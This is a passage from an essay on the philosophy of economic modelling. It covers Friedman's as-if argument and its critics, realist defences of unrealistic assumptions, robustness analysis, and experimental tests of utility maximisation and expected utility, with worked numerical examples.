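Friedman had another reason to trust the hypothesis about firms, independent of its predictive record. He argued that firms that act much as a maximiser would, whether from habit or by chance, prosper and expand. Other firms lose resources and survive only if someone keeps adding more.

Armen Alchian had made a similar argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), but drew a more modest conclusion. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road that was could predict where people would still be travelling later, although none of them had chosen wisely. Alchian stressed that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, so the survivors may just be luckier or slightly less bad than their rivals.

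In 1957 Tjalling Koopmans objected that if selection is the reason to believe in maximisation, economists should study selection directly. Blume and Easley did so in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002). They found that selection favours profit-maximising firms if firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, but may not if firms can also attract outside investment.

Their *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) examines whether markets select for accurate beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each year Carla and Dev divide their savings between an asset that pays out on heads and another that pays out on tails. Carla knows the odds and splits her savings 60:40, while Dev thinks the coin is fair and splits his equally. (Dividing savings in proportion to one's beliefs is optimal for someone with logarithmic utility.) The ratio of Carla's wealth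 to Dev's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when the coin lands heads and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it lands tails. In a typical decade, with six heads and four tails, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. Over a typical century it grows by a factor of about 7.5, and eventually Carla owns nearly all their combined wealth.

This assumes that they save equally. If Carla saves 95% of her wealth each year and Dev, who is more patient, saves 98%, his extra saving more than makes up for his false belief. Carla's wealth then falls by about 10% relative to his in a typical decade, and Dev takes over the market.

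Blume and Easley proved a general version of this for economies with bounded resources and complete markets, in which people can trade on every contingency. A trader's long-run survival then depends only on her patience and her beliefs, and among equally patient traders, those with less accurate beliefs vanish. The result can fail in incomplete markets, because someone who wrongly expects high returns may save so much that she outgrows better-informed traders. Real markets are incomplete, so the selection argument needs evidence about the particular market, and even where the argument holds, Carla's advantage builds slowly.

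Selection also adapts firms only to the conditions under which it has operated. In the Dixit-Stiglitz model, a firm that always adds 25% to its unit cost makes the highest possible profit if the elasticity of substitution is 5. If the elasticity falls to 3, the best mark-up rises to 50%. A firm that calculates its best price will then raise it, while a firm that adds 25% out of habit won't, even though the two behaved identically before.

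### The main objections

In 1963, Paul Samuelson made the best-known attack on what he called the "F-twist". As Hoover quotes him, this is the doctrine that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences are usefully accurate, and that the realism of its assumptions is irrelevant. Samuelson replied that a theory's assumptions are among its consequences, since any statement implies itself. So if all the consequences are true, the assumptions are true too. If only some are true, he argued, economists should keep those and discard the rest.

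Friedman's example of leaves suggests why a false hypothesis can be useful. We could replace the hypothesis that leaves seek sunlight with a list of rules, one for trees in open fields, another for trees on northern slopes, and so on. The list would contain nothing false about the minds of leaves, but it would be very long and no help with a tree in a situation nobody had listed. The false hypothesis summarises all the rules and extends to new cases, though Samuelson could fairly ask why anyone should trust it there.

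Herbert Simon, in the same 1963 discussion, thought that false premises were a necessary evil that scientists accept because of their limited computing capacity. He considered them tolerable because conclusions will be approximately right if the assumptions are close enough to the truth. He also argued that nobody can see directly whether a firm's price maximises its profit, because nobody sees the profit it would have made at other prices. But a researcher can watch managers at work and find out whether they try to maximise profit and how they calculate. If those facts contradict the theory, it is odd to set them aside in favour of an unchecked claim that the firm's prices maximise profit.

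Friedman could reply that the ball and the feather show why "close enough" has no meaning until someone has tested the predictions. Simon's principle also requires that small errors in the assumptions cause only small errors in the conclusions, which is often untrue. For the shopper who had to buy in packs, a tiny mistake about the price could double or halve the forecast. But these replies don't answer Simon's point about evidence, which seems to me the stronger part of his case.

 

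Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, distinguishes between the postulates that generate a hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions about the conditions of a test. Suppose an economist assumes that cigarette makers compete, and uses their price response to a tax to test whether they maximise profits. If the firms are colluding, either result is much weaker evidence about whether they maximise profits. So even someone who cares only about predictions has to care whether some assumptions are true.

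The philosopher Daniel Hausman's *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) argues that even if predictive success is all that matters in a theory, economists should not test it only by checking its predictions. Hausman compares a theory to a used car. A buyer who cares only about how the car drives would have no reason to look under the hood if she already knew how it would perform on every future trip. But she has only driven it around the block, and a worn part may reveal what will happen on a mountain road. Economists, too, have checked only some of a theory's predictions, and the truth of its assumptions is evidence about the rest.

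A defender of Friedman can point out that economists, unlike mechanics, often don't know which parts matter. Friedman accepted that assumptions can provide indirect evidence, and that interviews with managers might help to explain a failed prediction. These concessions bring him closer to Hausman, but they are hard to reconcile with his claim that comparing predictions with events is the only test.

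### Wrong about minds, right about behaviour

Which assumptions matter depends on the model. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) argue in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory* that attacking utility maximisation in general is pointless, because the assumption implies very little until the modeller specifies what people want and what they can choose. They add that a model can describe people's behaviour correctly even if the thoughts it attributes to them are implausible. Lehtinen (2013) later distinguished the two properties by calling an assumption "realistic" if it identifies the correct causes of behaviour and "accurate" if it describes the behaviour correctly.

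A model can predict well even if it is wrong about how people choose, as an example that Gary Becker discussed in 1962 shows. Suppose a thousand shoppers have 100 each, and each picks at random what share to spend on good x. On average they spend half, so they buy about 25 units each at a price of 2, and 12.5 at a price of 4. Their total purchases are almost the same as those of a thousand Cobb-Douglas consumers who give both goods equal weight. The limit on their spending produces this pattern, even though none of them is maximising anything. A shopkeeper could safely use the Cobb-Douglas function to forecast total sales, but it would be a mistake to infer the shoppers' tastes from it, because they chose at random.

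In other models the conclusion depends heavily on people's goals. William Niskanen tried to explain the growth of government by assuming that bureaucrats maximise their budgets, and concluded that public agencies produce more than legislatures want. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski note that the conclusion doesn't follow if bureaucrats want something else, so it matters whether the assumption is true. There is reason to doubt it, since the legislature controls the money and an ambitious manager may win promotion by cutting costs.

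### When the circumstances change

A description of behaviour may stop being accurate when people have reason to behave differently. Robert Lucas made this objection to the large macroeconomic models of his day in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment is 6% whenever inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation. For many years inflation varies between 1% and 3%, and people always expect 2%. Unemployment is therefore 7% when inflation is 1%, and 5% when inflation is 3%. A researcher who ignores expectations will find that 8% minus the inflation rate predicts unemployment perfectly. The government then aims for 4% inflation to get 4% unemployment. At first this works, because people still expect 2%. Once they expect 4%, unemployment goes back to 6% and inflation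 stays at 4%.

The government needed to know that the researcher's formula was wrong before it changed the policy, but until then the formula had fitted the data as well as the true relationship did. Only evidence about why unemployment moved with inflation could have distinguished them. An instrumentalist can reject the formula for its false prediction, but only after the policy change has exposed the error. Friedman himself warned in a 1967 lecture that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last, mainly by reasoning about how workers' expectations would adjust.

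Lucas wanted economists to build models from people's tastes and the available technology, which he hoped would stay the same when policy changed. This is a reason other than tractability to use utility-maximising models, but it holds only if the utility function in the model is stable. The utility function of the single consumer who stood in for Ann and Bob changes when the government moves money between them.

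Anyone who applies a model of people to software agents faces a similar problem, because the agents have changed. Suppose a shop pays 8 for an item and sells it for 10, having learned from years of sales that its customers' elasticity of substitution is 5. If customers start using programs that compare prices at every shop in the country, and the elasticity rises to 21, the most profitable mark-up falls from 25% to 5%, which gives a price of 8.40. If other shops' prices stay the same, the shop will sell less than 3% as much at 10 as it would at 8.40. The shop could not have predicted this from its sales records, however well the old model fitted them. A shopkeeper who knew that her customers had stayed because comparing prices was a chore could have predicted it.

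## Can a model with false assumptions reveal something true?

A shopkeeper could foresee the effect of price-comparison programs if she was right about why her customers had stayed, even if she was wrong about their incomes and tastes. Realists defend economic models on similar grounds. They think a good model must describe something true, usually a cause that operates in the world, but can do so even if many of its assumptions are false. How convincing this is depends on why the false assumptions are there.

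### Three uses of one false sentence

Alan Musgrave pointed out in 1981 that economists can use the same false sentence to make different claims. Lehtinen, in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics*, gives the example of assuming that the government balances its budget, which most governments don't do in most years.

- As a negligibility assumption, it means that the deficit makes too little difference to matter. An economist who wants to know who ends up paying a three-point rise in VAT on groceries can probably say this safely.
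- As a domain assumption, it means that the theory applies only to governments that do balance their budgets.
- As a heuristic assumption, it means that the deficit does matter, but that the economist will work out the simple case first and add the deficit later.

A critic who complains that budgets don't balance hasn't addressed any of these claims. But an economist can also abuse the ambiguity. If she first calls the deficit negligible, then says after a failed prediction that her theory was only ever about balanced budgets, she has narrowed the theory to a handful of countries without changing its wording.

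Mäki, who refined Musgrave's list, adds that the restated claim must be about the economy. An assumption may make a model elegant or help get it published, but these are facts about economists and don't justify the model as a description of the economy.

### Isolating one cause

The best-developed realist defence is Mäki's. In *Realistic realism about unrealistic models*, he calls many false assumptions "strategic falsehoods", which economists use to separate one cause from everything else that affects the outcome. Where an experimenter would physically shut out draughts and vibrations, a theorist assumes that there are none.

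His favourite example is J. H. von Thünen's model of farming, first published in 1826. It has a single city on a plain with no rivers or hills, equally fertile everywhere and closed to the outside world. Suppose a hectare of vegetables next to the city earns 500 a year, and loses 50 for every mile the farmer carts the crop. A hectare of grain earns 200 and loses only 10 a mile. Vegetables then earn more within 7.5 miles of the city, grain earns more from there to 20 miles, and nobody farms further out, so the crops form rings around the city.

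Real cities don't have such rings. If a river crosses the plain, and boats carry goods at a fifth of the cost of carts, farmers on the banks will grow vegetables up to 37.5 miles from the city. The rings disappear, but farmers still weigh what a crop earns against the cost of moving it, which is the cause von Thünen wanted to isolate. Mäki concludes that the model can be true of this mechanism even though its assumptions and the rings it predicts are false. For an actual farmer ten miles from a city, the model would show that distance is a reason not to grow vegetables, but not that she grows grain, because her soil may be a stronger reason to grow vegetables.

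Daniel Hausman defends economics by treating claims such as "people prefer more to less" as inexact laws, which hold only if other things are equal, and nobody can list all those other things. A farmer who turns down a good offer for her grandfather's orchard is an exception. To stop economists from excusing every failure as an exception, Hausman requires that such a law be reliable in its field, and that economists can usually identify what interfered when it fails. Mäki instead locates the inexactness in a model's predictions. He thinks a model may be exactly right about the cause it isolates, but its predictions about real farms will be rough because it leaves out most of what affects those farms.

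Mäki admits that economists make some assumptions only because the mathematics requires them, not to isolate a cause. He considers these assumptions harmless as long as they don't distort what the economist believes about how the economy works. If economists regularly put convenience ahead of those beliefs, he suspects they are studying the model as a substitute for the world rather than a means of learning about it.

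### Assumptions made for the mathematics

Hindriks made these assumptions a separate category in Musgrave's scheme. In *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology* (2006), he argues that a realist should want to replace them because they are not even approximately true. *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks 2005) shows economists replacing such assumptions in a series of attempts to measure how fast productivity grows and how far prices exceed marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), neither of which any firm reports.

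In 1957 Robert Solow measured productivity growth as the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. To weight the two inputs correctly he needed to know marginal cost, so he assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost. He could then use each input's share of revenue as its weight.

Suppose wages take 60% of an industry's revenue. In a boom, labour and output per machine both rise by 5%. In the slump that follows, labour per machine falls by 5% and output per machine by 4%. Solow's method attributes 3 percentage points of each change in output per machine to labour (60% of 5%). Productivity therefore seems to grow by 2% in the boom and shrink by 1% in the slump.

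Hall suspected that much of this swing was an illusion. If firms charge more than marginal cost, then labour's share of revenue understates what labour adds to output, and the 3 points have to be multiplied by the ratio of price to marginal cost. But this leaves two unknowns, the ratio and productivity growth. This is why Hall assumed a constant rate of productivity growth. Only one ratio then fits both years in the example. At 1.5, labour accounts for 4.5 points, productivity grows by 0.5% in each year, and the mark-up is 50%. (With real data, Hall had to allow for random variation, and needed some outside influence on employment that did not itself affect productivity.)

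The answer is very sensitive to this assumption. If productivity in fact grew by 1.5% in the boom and shrank by 0.5% in the slump, the same labour and output figures would imply a mark-up of only about 17%.

Hindriks notes that people could accept Hall's assumption for different reasons. Hall himself thought that sudden changes in productivity were a minor cause of booms and slumps, so he could call the error negligible. An economist who thinks such changes drive the business cycle could accept the assumption only for tractability, and might not accept it even then. The classification depends partly on what the modeller believes, so we can't use it to settle whether the assumption does harm.

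In 1995 Werner Roeger found a way to avoid the assumption. He calculated productivity growth once from quantities and once from prices, then subtracted one from the other so that productivity cancelled out. Using the same data as Hall, he got substantially lower mark-ups, which agreed better with a separate study of the American car industry. But neither economist could compare his estimates with the true mark-ups, because nobody observes marginal cost. Hindriks argues that this made the truth of their assumptions especially important to them, contrary to the usual reading of Friedman's essay.

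### Cartwright's objection

Hall's assumption was at least about something a later economist could measure differently or avoid. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright worries more about assumptions that have no clear counterpart in the world.

In *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics*, Cartwright (2005) doesn't object to false assumptions in general, and she thinks critics have unfairly attacked economists for making unrealistic ones. She compares economic models with Galileo's experiments, in which he rolled balls down a ramp. A smoother ramp reduced friction, a known disturbance, and with most of it gone the ball's motion showed what gravity contributes. The result is useful elsewhere because gravity pulls just as hard on a ball on a rough ramp.

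She objects to what economists add to their models. They have only a few general principles, such as that people pursue their own interests, and very little follows from these alone. To prove anything, an economist has to specify a small artificial economy in detail, including how long people live, how they bargain over wages and what form their utility functions take. These details add structure rather than remove disturbances, and the result may depend on them instead of on the cause the economist meant to isolate.

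One of Cartwright's examples is a 1992 model by Christopher Pissarides, in which people lose skills while they are out of work. After a bad year, employers expect less of job applicants, so they create fewer jobs and unemployment persists. The model assumes that people live for two periods and that every job lasts for one. Lost skills might have a different effect if working lives were longer, so longer working lives are not just a disturbance that hides the effect, as friction hides the effect of gravity. Pissarides proved that lost skills prolong unemployment in his artificial economy, but Cartwright argues that the rigour of the proof doesn't help us decide whether they do so in ours.

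The Dixit-Stiglitz model is a clear example of the problem, since its fixed margins come from the convenient assumption of constant elasticity and not from competition between varied products. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The map is not the territory* extends Cartwright's criticism to Robert Lucas, who wanted theories that could be "put on a computer and run". A complete artificial economy needs an extremely long list of simplifying assumptions, any of which might be responsible for the result.

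Anna Alexandrova, writing about auctions, calls assumptions of this kind "derivation facilitators". Suppose two people submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays what she bid. Each knows her own value for the item, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each bids half her own value, so someone who values the item at 60 bids 30. The assumption that all values are equally likely is there to make the algebra easy. It doesn't remove a disturbance, since bidders must have some beliefs about each other, and an adviser to a real auction seldom knows what those beliefs are. If high values are more likely than low ones, the same person might bid 40.

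Alexandrova studied how economists designed the US government's radio spectrum auctions in the 1990s. In her account, they could not derive the best rules from a theorem, because no model's assumptions were close enough to the real case. They used theory to identify what might matter, then ran laboratory experiments to see which rules worked together. If models are useful in this way, the auction model provides the hypothesis that a real bidder will bid less than the item is worth to her, and the experiment provides the reason to believe it.

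### Changing the assumptions to see what survives

The natural way to test whether a result depends on an arbitrary detail is to change the detail. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that economists do this constantly, although often one person builds the original model and others vary it. The paper divides assumptions into three groups: substantial assumptions describe the cause of interest, Galilean assumptions exclude other causes, and the rest are tractability assumptions. The danger is that the result might depend on the tractability assumptions.

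They illustrate the method with Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in some regions. The model has two identical regions. Farm workers are divided equally between them and cannot move, but factory workers can. Factories have economies of scale, and their goods are costly to ship.

Simple arithmetic shows why a firm might build in a crowded region. A furniture maker expects to sell 100 tables, 60 to farm workers (half in each region) and 40 to factory workers, who all live in the East. So she expects to sell 70 tables in the East and 30 in the West. A plant costs 400, and sending a table to the other region costs 10. Including shipping, one plant in the East would cost her 700, one in the West 1,100, and one in each region 800. She builds in the East, and the workers she hires there become customers for the next firm. If shipping cost 15 a table, the single eastern plant would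 cost 850 in all, so she would build in both regions. She would also build in both if shipping stayed at 10 but a plant cost 250.

Krugman's model is much richer. Its consumers maximise utility, and firms that crowd together face tougher competition, which pushes them apart. In the model, industry clusters when economies of scale are large, firms have a lot of market power and transport is cheap. To derive this, Krugman used the constant-elasticity utility function from the Dixit-Stiglitz model. He also assumed that a fixed fraction of every cargo melts away in transit like an iceberg, so he didn't have to model a transport industry.

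The robustness argument proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the substantial assumptions: economies of scale, imperfect competition, costly transport, and a mixture of mobile and immobile activities.
2. Replace the convenient ones. In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano, Takatoshi Tabuchi and Jacques-François Thisse gave consumers a quadratic utility function and made transport cost a fixed sum per unit. Other economists changed the production side, so that factories used both skilled and unskilled labour.
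3. See whether the result survives. In these cases it did, at least in its main outline.
4. Conclude that the result probably comes from what the models share, and not from melting cargoes or a constant elasticity.

It matters that the replacement assumptions are false in a different way. Suppose a firm makes something for 8, sells it at home for 10, and spends another 2 to supply a distant customer. If it faces a constant elasticity of demand of 5, it will charge that customer 12.50, because it adds its usual 25% to the transport cost too. If it faces the straight-line demand that comes from quadratic utility, it will charge 11 and absorb half the transport cost. Neither demand curve is obviously more realistic, but a conclusion that holds under both is unlikely to depend on how firms pass on transport costs.

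Sometimes a result does not hold when an assumption is changed. Krugman assumed that farm goods cost nothing to ship. If shipping them is expensive enough, industry stays spread out, because food would cost more in a region crowded with factory workers. Kuorikoski and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of another cause that Krugman had excluded, rather than as a sign that his result was a mathematical accident. That is reasonable here because food is costly to ship, but they acknowledge that judgements about how to interpret such failures can be wrong.

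They don't regard robustness as a substitute for data. Agreement among the models would be of no interest if there were no reason to think that real factories have economies of scale. But an economist who is confident about economies of scale, and not at all confident about melting cargoes, learns from that agreement that her conclusion depends on the assumption she believes. This supports the claim that if a real furniture maker has large economies of scale and cheap transport, she has a reason to build where other firms have built. We would need evidence about her to know how strong that reason is and whether she will act on it.

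This method has tested some parts of these models much more than others. Consumers maximise utility in both Krugman's version and the 2002 version, so replacing one utility function with another tests the choice of function but not the assumption that consumers maximise. To test that assumption, an economist would have to replace the maximisers, for example with Becker's shoppers who choose at random. Economists value such work; Kuorikoski and colleagues remark that a proof that some result fails without rationality can get into the most prestigious journals.

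### How much does agreement between models prove?

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that models may agree because of something they have in common, not because of anything in the world. Jay Odenbaugh and Alexandrova made a similar objection in *Buyer Beware* (2011), partly about economics. They argued that economists vary a few convenient assumptions and leave many others alone, so a result that holds under those changes may still depend on an assumption nobody has changed. They concluded that robustness analysis is a way of discovering hypotheses about causes, not of confirming them. Kuorikoski and colleagues had already conceded that economists have not checked every assumption in the geographical models, and they treat the support that robustness provides as a matter of degree. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much the unchecked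 assumptions should worry us.

Chiara Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness Analysis and Tractability in Modeling*, used geographical economics to illustrate how convenient assumptions often come in sets, so that a modeller who replaces one has to replace others to keep the model solvable. The 2002 model changed the utility function and the transport costs together. Melting cargoes suit a constant elasticity because they multiply the cost of supplying a distant customer by a fixed number, and the firm then multiplies its price by the same number. That relationship does not hold with quadratic utility. A result that survives several changes at once still gives some reassurance, but two errors might have cancelled out. If the result fails, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

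In 2021 Margherita Harris criticised the reasoning from agreement itself, which resembles reasoning about witnesses. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each witness always confirms it if it is true but has a one-in-five chance of confirming it if it is false. One confirmation raises its probability to 83%. A second, from a witness who makes mistakes independently, raises it to 96%, but a second from someone who merely repeats the first adds nothing. Whether a conclusion follows from some assumptions is a matter of logic, not chance, so Kuorikoski and colleagues call two assumptions independent when the modeller has no positive reason to think that if one leads her astray, the other will too. Harris argued that the independence this argument requires is not available, and that more plausible versions of it fail in most if not all real cases. Independence does seem hard to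 achieve between nearly identical models, because an economist who learns that a false conclusion follows from one would normally become more suspicious of the other.

Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, accepts that robustness analysis can work but thinks its defenders apply it too widely. It is useful if the alternatives are equally unrealistic, but some convenient assumptions have a known, better replacement. Newton worked out a planet's orbit as if it were the only planet, because the mathematics for including the others did not yet exist. There is no point in testing his result against other false assumptions when we can now include the other planets. The same is true of the shop that sold only in packs of 12, because an economist can include the packs in the calculation.

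Fuller concludes that the reason someone made an assumption is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An assumption made purely for tractability may have an obvious correction, several equally bad alternatives, or an effect too small to matter.

### Asking less of a model

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that isolation describes what modellers do. In his view, they usually construct an imaginary market rather than start from a real one and strip things away. Mäki replies that a model can isolate a cause however its author arrived at it. But Sugden also concluded in *Credible Worlds* (2000) that we learn from models in much the way we learn from other places.

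One of Sugden's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling laid out two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The coins soon separated into blocks, although the rule would have let every coin stay in a mixed neighbourhood. Someone who has seen a pattern in several American cities may reasonably expect it in another. Sugden thinks Schelling's imaginary city can support the same kind of inference, provided that it is credible, meaning that we can see how it could be real. Comparing models with one another can't replace this inference from a model to the real world, because it involves only models.

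This would let us conclude that a real household's preferences could contribute to strong segregation even if they are mild, but not that they are mild. Credibility is also a risky standard for economists to apply to their own work. If Krugman is right that familiar assumptions come to seem natural, economists may find a world of maximisers credible because they have used such models for so long.

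Itzhak Gilboa and three co-authors proposed in 2014 that models work as analogies. An economist with a new problem compares it with past cases and with models, which serve as imaginary cases. The more alike their situations are, the more she can expect a real agent to behave like the one in the model, but she has to judge the likeness herself.

The same economists later described a use for models that requires no forecast. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, suggest that a theory predicts an outcome if the outcome follows from every plausible way of modelling the situation. If an argument works under only some of those models, the theory can be used to criticise it. Suppose a government plans a tax of 2 on a product that sells a million units a year, and expects to raise 2 million. An economist can object that people will probably buy less at the higher price, even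 if she doesn't know how much less.

They also apply the distinction to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. If the players care only about money, the second should accept a tiny offer. If she also cares about pride or fairness, she may refuse it. Both assumptions are plausible, so game theory doesn't predict whether a real person will accept 5 out of 100, but it does undermine the argument that she must accept because 5 is better than nothing. This use of models is modest and fairly secure, though people may disagree about which models are plausible.

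In *Comments on Economic Models, Economics, and Economists* (2017), the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein compares a model to a story or fable. He begins his undergraduate course by reading out a Chekhov story in which an employer plays a trick on his children's nanny to teach her to stand up for herself. Nobody would use the story to forecast how often employees submit to unfair treatment. He thinks a model can, at best, help us see that an outcome is possible, or that some element may be critical to it. He reports that in forty years no model has persuaded him that economic theory might have direct practical use.

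Rubinstein nevertheless thinks a model should have some connection with reality, and he looks for it in the assumptions rather than the predictions, the reverse of Friedman's advice. Readers judge a story by whether its situation is plausible, not by whether its ending came true. He also says a good model is about human beings, "not computers and not bees". But his own test may not favour humans. A program that calculates the cheapest site for a furniture factory fits the assumption of cost minimisation better than an owner who would like to live by the sea.

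## How well do these models predict human behaviour?

Rubinstein judges a model by whether its situation is plausible, but most applied economists want to know whether people do what the model predicts. Whether they do depends on how much the model assumes. In simple experiments, many people's choices come fairly close to fitting some utility function, but they often don't fit the particular functions economists like to use.

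Economists can't test even the general idea without one extra assumption. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a utility function that gives every option the same number fits any data, because someone who is indifferent between everything maximises her utility whatever she buys. Economists therefore assume that people prefer having more to having less. Under this assumption, a shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost less must prefer the one she bought, since she could have bought the other and had money left over. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference.

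### When purchases contradict each other

Suppose a shopper buys two goods, x and y, on two occasions:

| Price of x | Price of y | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of her other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 of x and 2 of y | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 of x and 1 of y | 5 | 4 |

She chose a different basket each time, paying 5 when she could have bought the other for 4. She would therefore have to prefer each basket to the other, which is impossible if her preferences stayed the same.

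The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer loops in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If her purchases show, either directly or through a chain of other baskets, that A is at least as good as B, then under GARP she must never buy B when A would have cost less.

Anyone who maximises utility and prefers more to less obeys GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits all of them. Suppose the shopper had instead bought 3 of x and 1 of y at the first prices, and 1 of x and 3 of y at the second. Each basket costs 5 when she buys it, and the other would have cost 7, so her choices don't contradict each other. One utility function that fits is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. At the first prices she spends x + 2y, so with a budget of 5 her utility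 cannot exceed 5, and her basket gives her 5. The same reasoning applies at the second prices, where she spends 2x + y.

Afriat also showed that the utility function can always be continuous and concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less utility. Economists find both properties convenient, and if a shopper obeys GARP, no finite list of her purchases at fixed prices could show that her utility function lacks them. Purchases can contradict more specific assumptions. This consistent shopper spends 60% of her money on x at the first prices and 40% at the second. A Cobb-Douglas consumer would spend the same share both times, so the two purchases rule out that textbook function even though they fit utility maximisation. Dziewulski and colleagues also note that a true maximiser may break GARP if every good comes only in whole units, but not if she can also buy something divisible,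 even if the researcher has no record of it.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single contradiction is enough to fail it, so researchers also use a score that Afriat proposed, the critical cost efficiency index. They count a basket as rejected only if it would have cost no more than a set fraction of what the shopper spent, and they lower that fraction until the contradictions disappear. In the table, the rejected baskets cost four fifths of what she paid, so her efficiency score is 0.8. A score of 1 normally means no contradictions, although *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that GARP can still fail if some of the baskets cost exactly the same. The test requires only a record of choices, so researchers can also apply it to software, as in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023).

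Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that a score of 0.8 doesn't show that someone wastes 20% of her money. Waste implies a level of satisfaction she could have reached for less money, but no utility function fits her choices, so it is unclear what that level would be. The score is also a poor measure of how often people are inconsistent. In one of his examples, a shopper who follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten gets the same score, 0.8, as one who switches between two sets of tastes every period.

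### Consistency among Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each round, so they were like two goods with changing prices. For each round, the computer picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid out one randomly chosen round at four points to the euro.

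The average efficiency score was 0.881. About 23% of participants never contradicted themselves, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested for treating someone as a maximiser. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random. These simulated participants averaged 0.659, and all of them broke GARP at least once. The test could therefore detect random choice, and most people did much better than random without being perfectly consistent.

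Younger, richer and better-educated participants were more consistent on average. Choi and colleagues then compared the wealth of about 500 households with the consistency score of whoever managed each household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. The relationship changed little when they also adjusted for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. Some unmeasured trait could contribute to both consistency and wealth, but the result suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the experiment.

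A consistent person may still choose badly. Someone who puts every point into the blue account scores 1, even in rounds where blue points cost more than red ones and are no more likely to pay out. When Choi and colleagues extended the test to catch such choices, the average score fell to 0.733. Someone who always splits the points equally also scores 1, but may be following a rule of thumb rather than working out what they like best. A high score therefore supports the as-if claim but is not evidence about how people think.

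### Choices under risk

GARP allows any stable ranking of baskets. Expected utility is more demanding, because it requires people to weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. The French economist Maurice Allais published a famous challenge to it in 1953, which involves two separate choices:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: 1 million for certain | B: 89% chance of 1 million, 10% chance of 5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
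| Second | C: 11% chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing | D: 10% chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose A and D, which expected utility doesn't allow. Give winning nothing a utility of 0. Someone who prefers A to B must then value 1 million more than 0.89 times the utility of 1 million plus 0.10 times the utility of 5 million. Subtracting 0.89 times the utility of 1 million from both sides gives

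0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million)

But this means C has a higher expected utility than D. The only difference between the two choices is that A and B both include an 89% chance of 1 million, which C and D replace with an 89% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, a part that both options share should not affect which is better.

A person who chooses A and D may still have a complete and stable ranking of all four gambles. Some utility function represents that ranking, though it can't be a probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The Allais pattern is therefore evidence against expected utility, but not against every utility-maximising model.

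The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed an alternative, prospect theory, in 1979. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. They also act as though they gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

Decision weights can account for the Allais pattern. Suppose 1 million has a utility of 1 and 5 million a utility of 1.2. The expected utility of B is then 1.01, slightly more than A's 1. Now suppose a person gives chances of 10%, 11% and 89% weights of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.70, but still gives certainty a weight of 1. B is now worth 0.70 + 0.19 × 1.2, or about 0.93, so she chooses A. In the other choice, C is worth 0.20 and D about 0.23, so she chooses D.

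Tversky and Kahneman (1992) reported that experiments with both real and hypothetical payoffs had confirmed violations of expected utility. They also described framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are presented as gains or losses. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the methods of the original prospect theory study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker.

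These patterns are real, but they don't show that prospect theory makes better forecasts. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, point out that economists still disagree about which formula counts as the theory. They also doubt that behavioural theories in general predict more accurately than standard ones. One reason is that a theory designed to fit more kinds of behaviour usually rules out less.

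### The right direction but the wrong size

Standard models can also go badly wrong about ordinary financial decisions. *Structural Behavioral Economics* (DellaVigna, 2018) discusses an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Participation rose from about 45% to about 90%. A utility-maximising model predicts some increase, because signing up takes effort and a few people might not bother. DellaVigna asked how much effort signing up would have to take to explain a rise this large.

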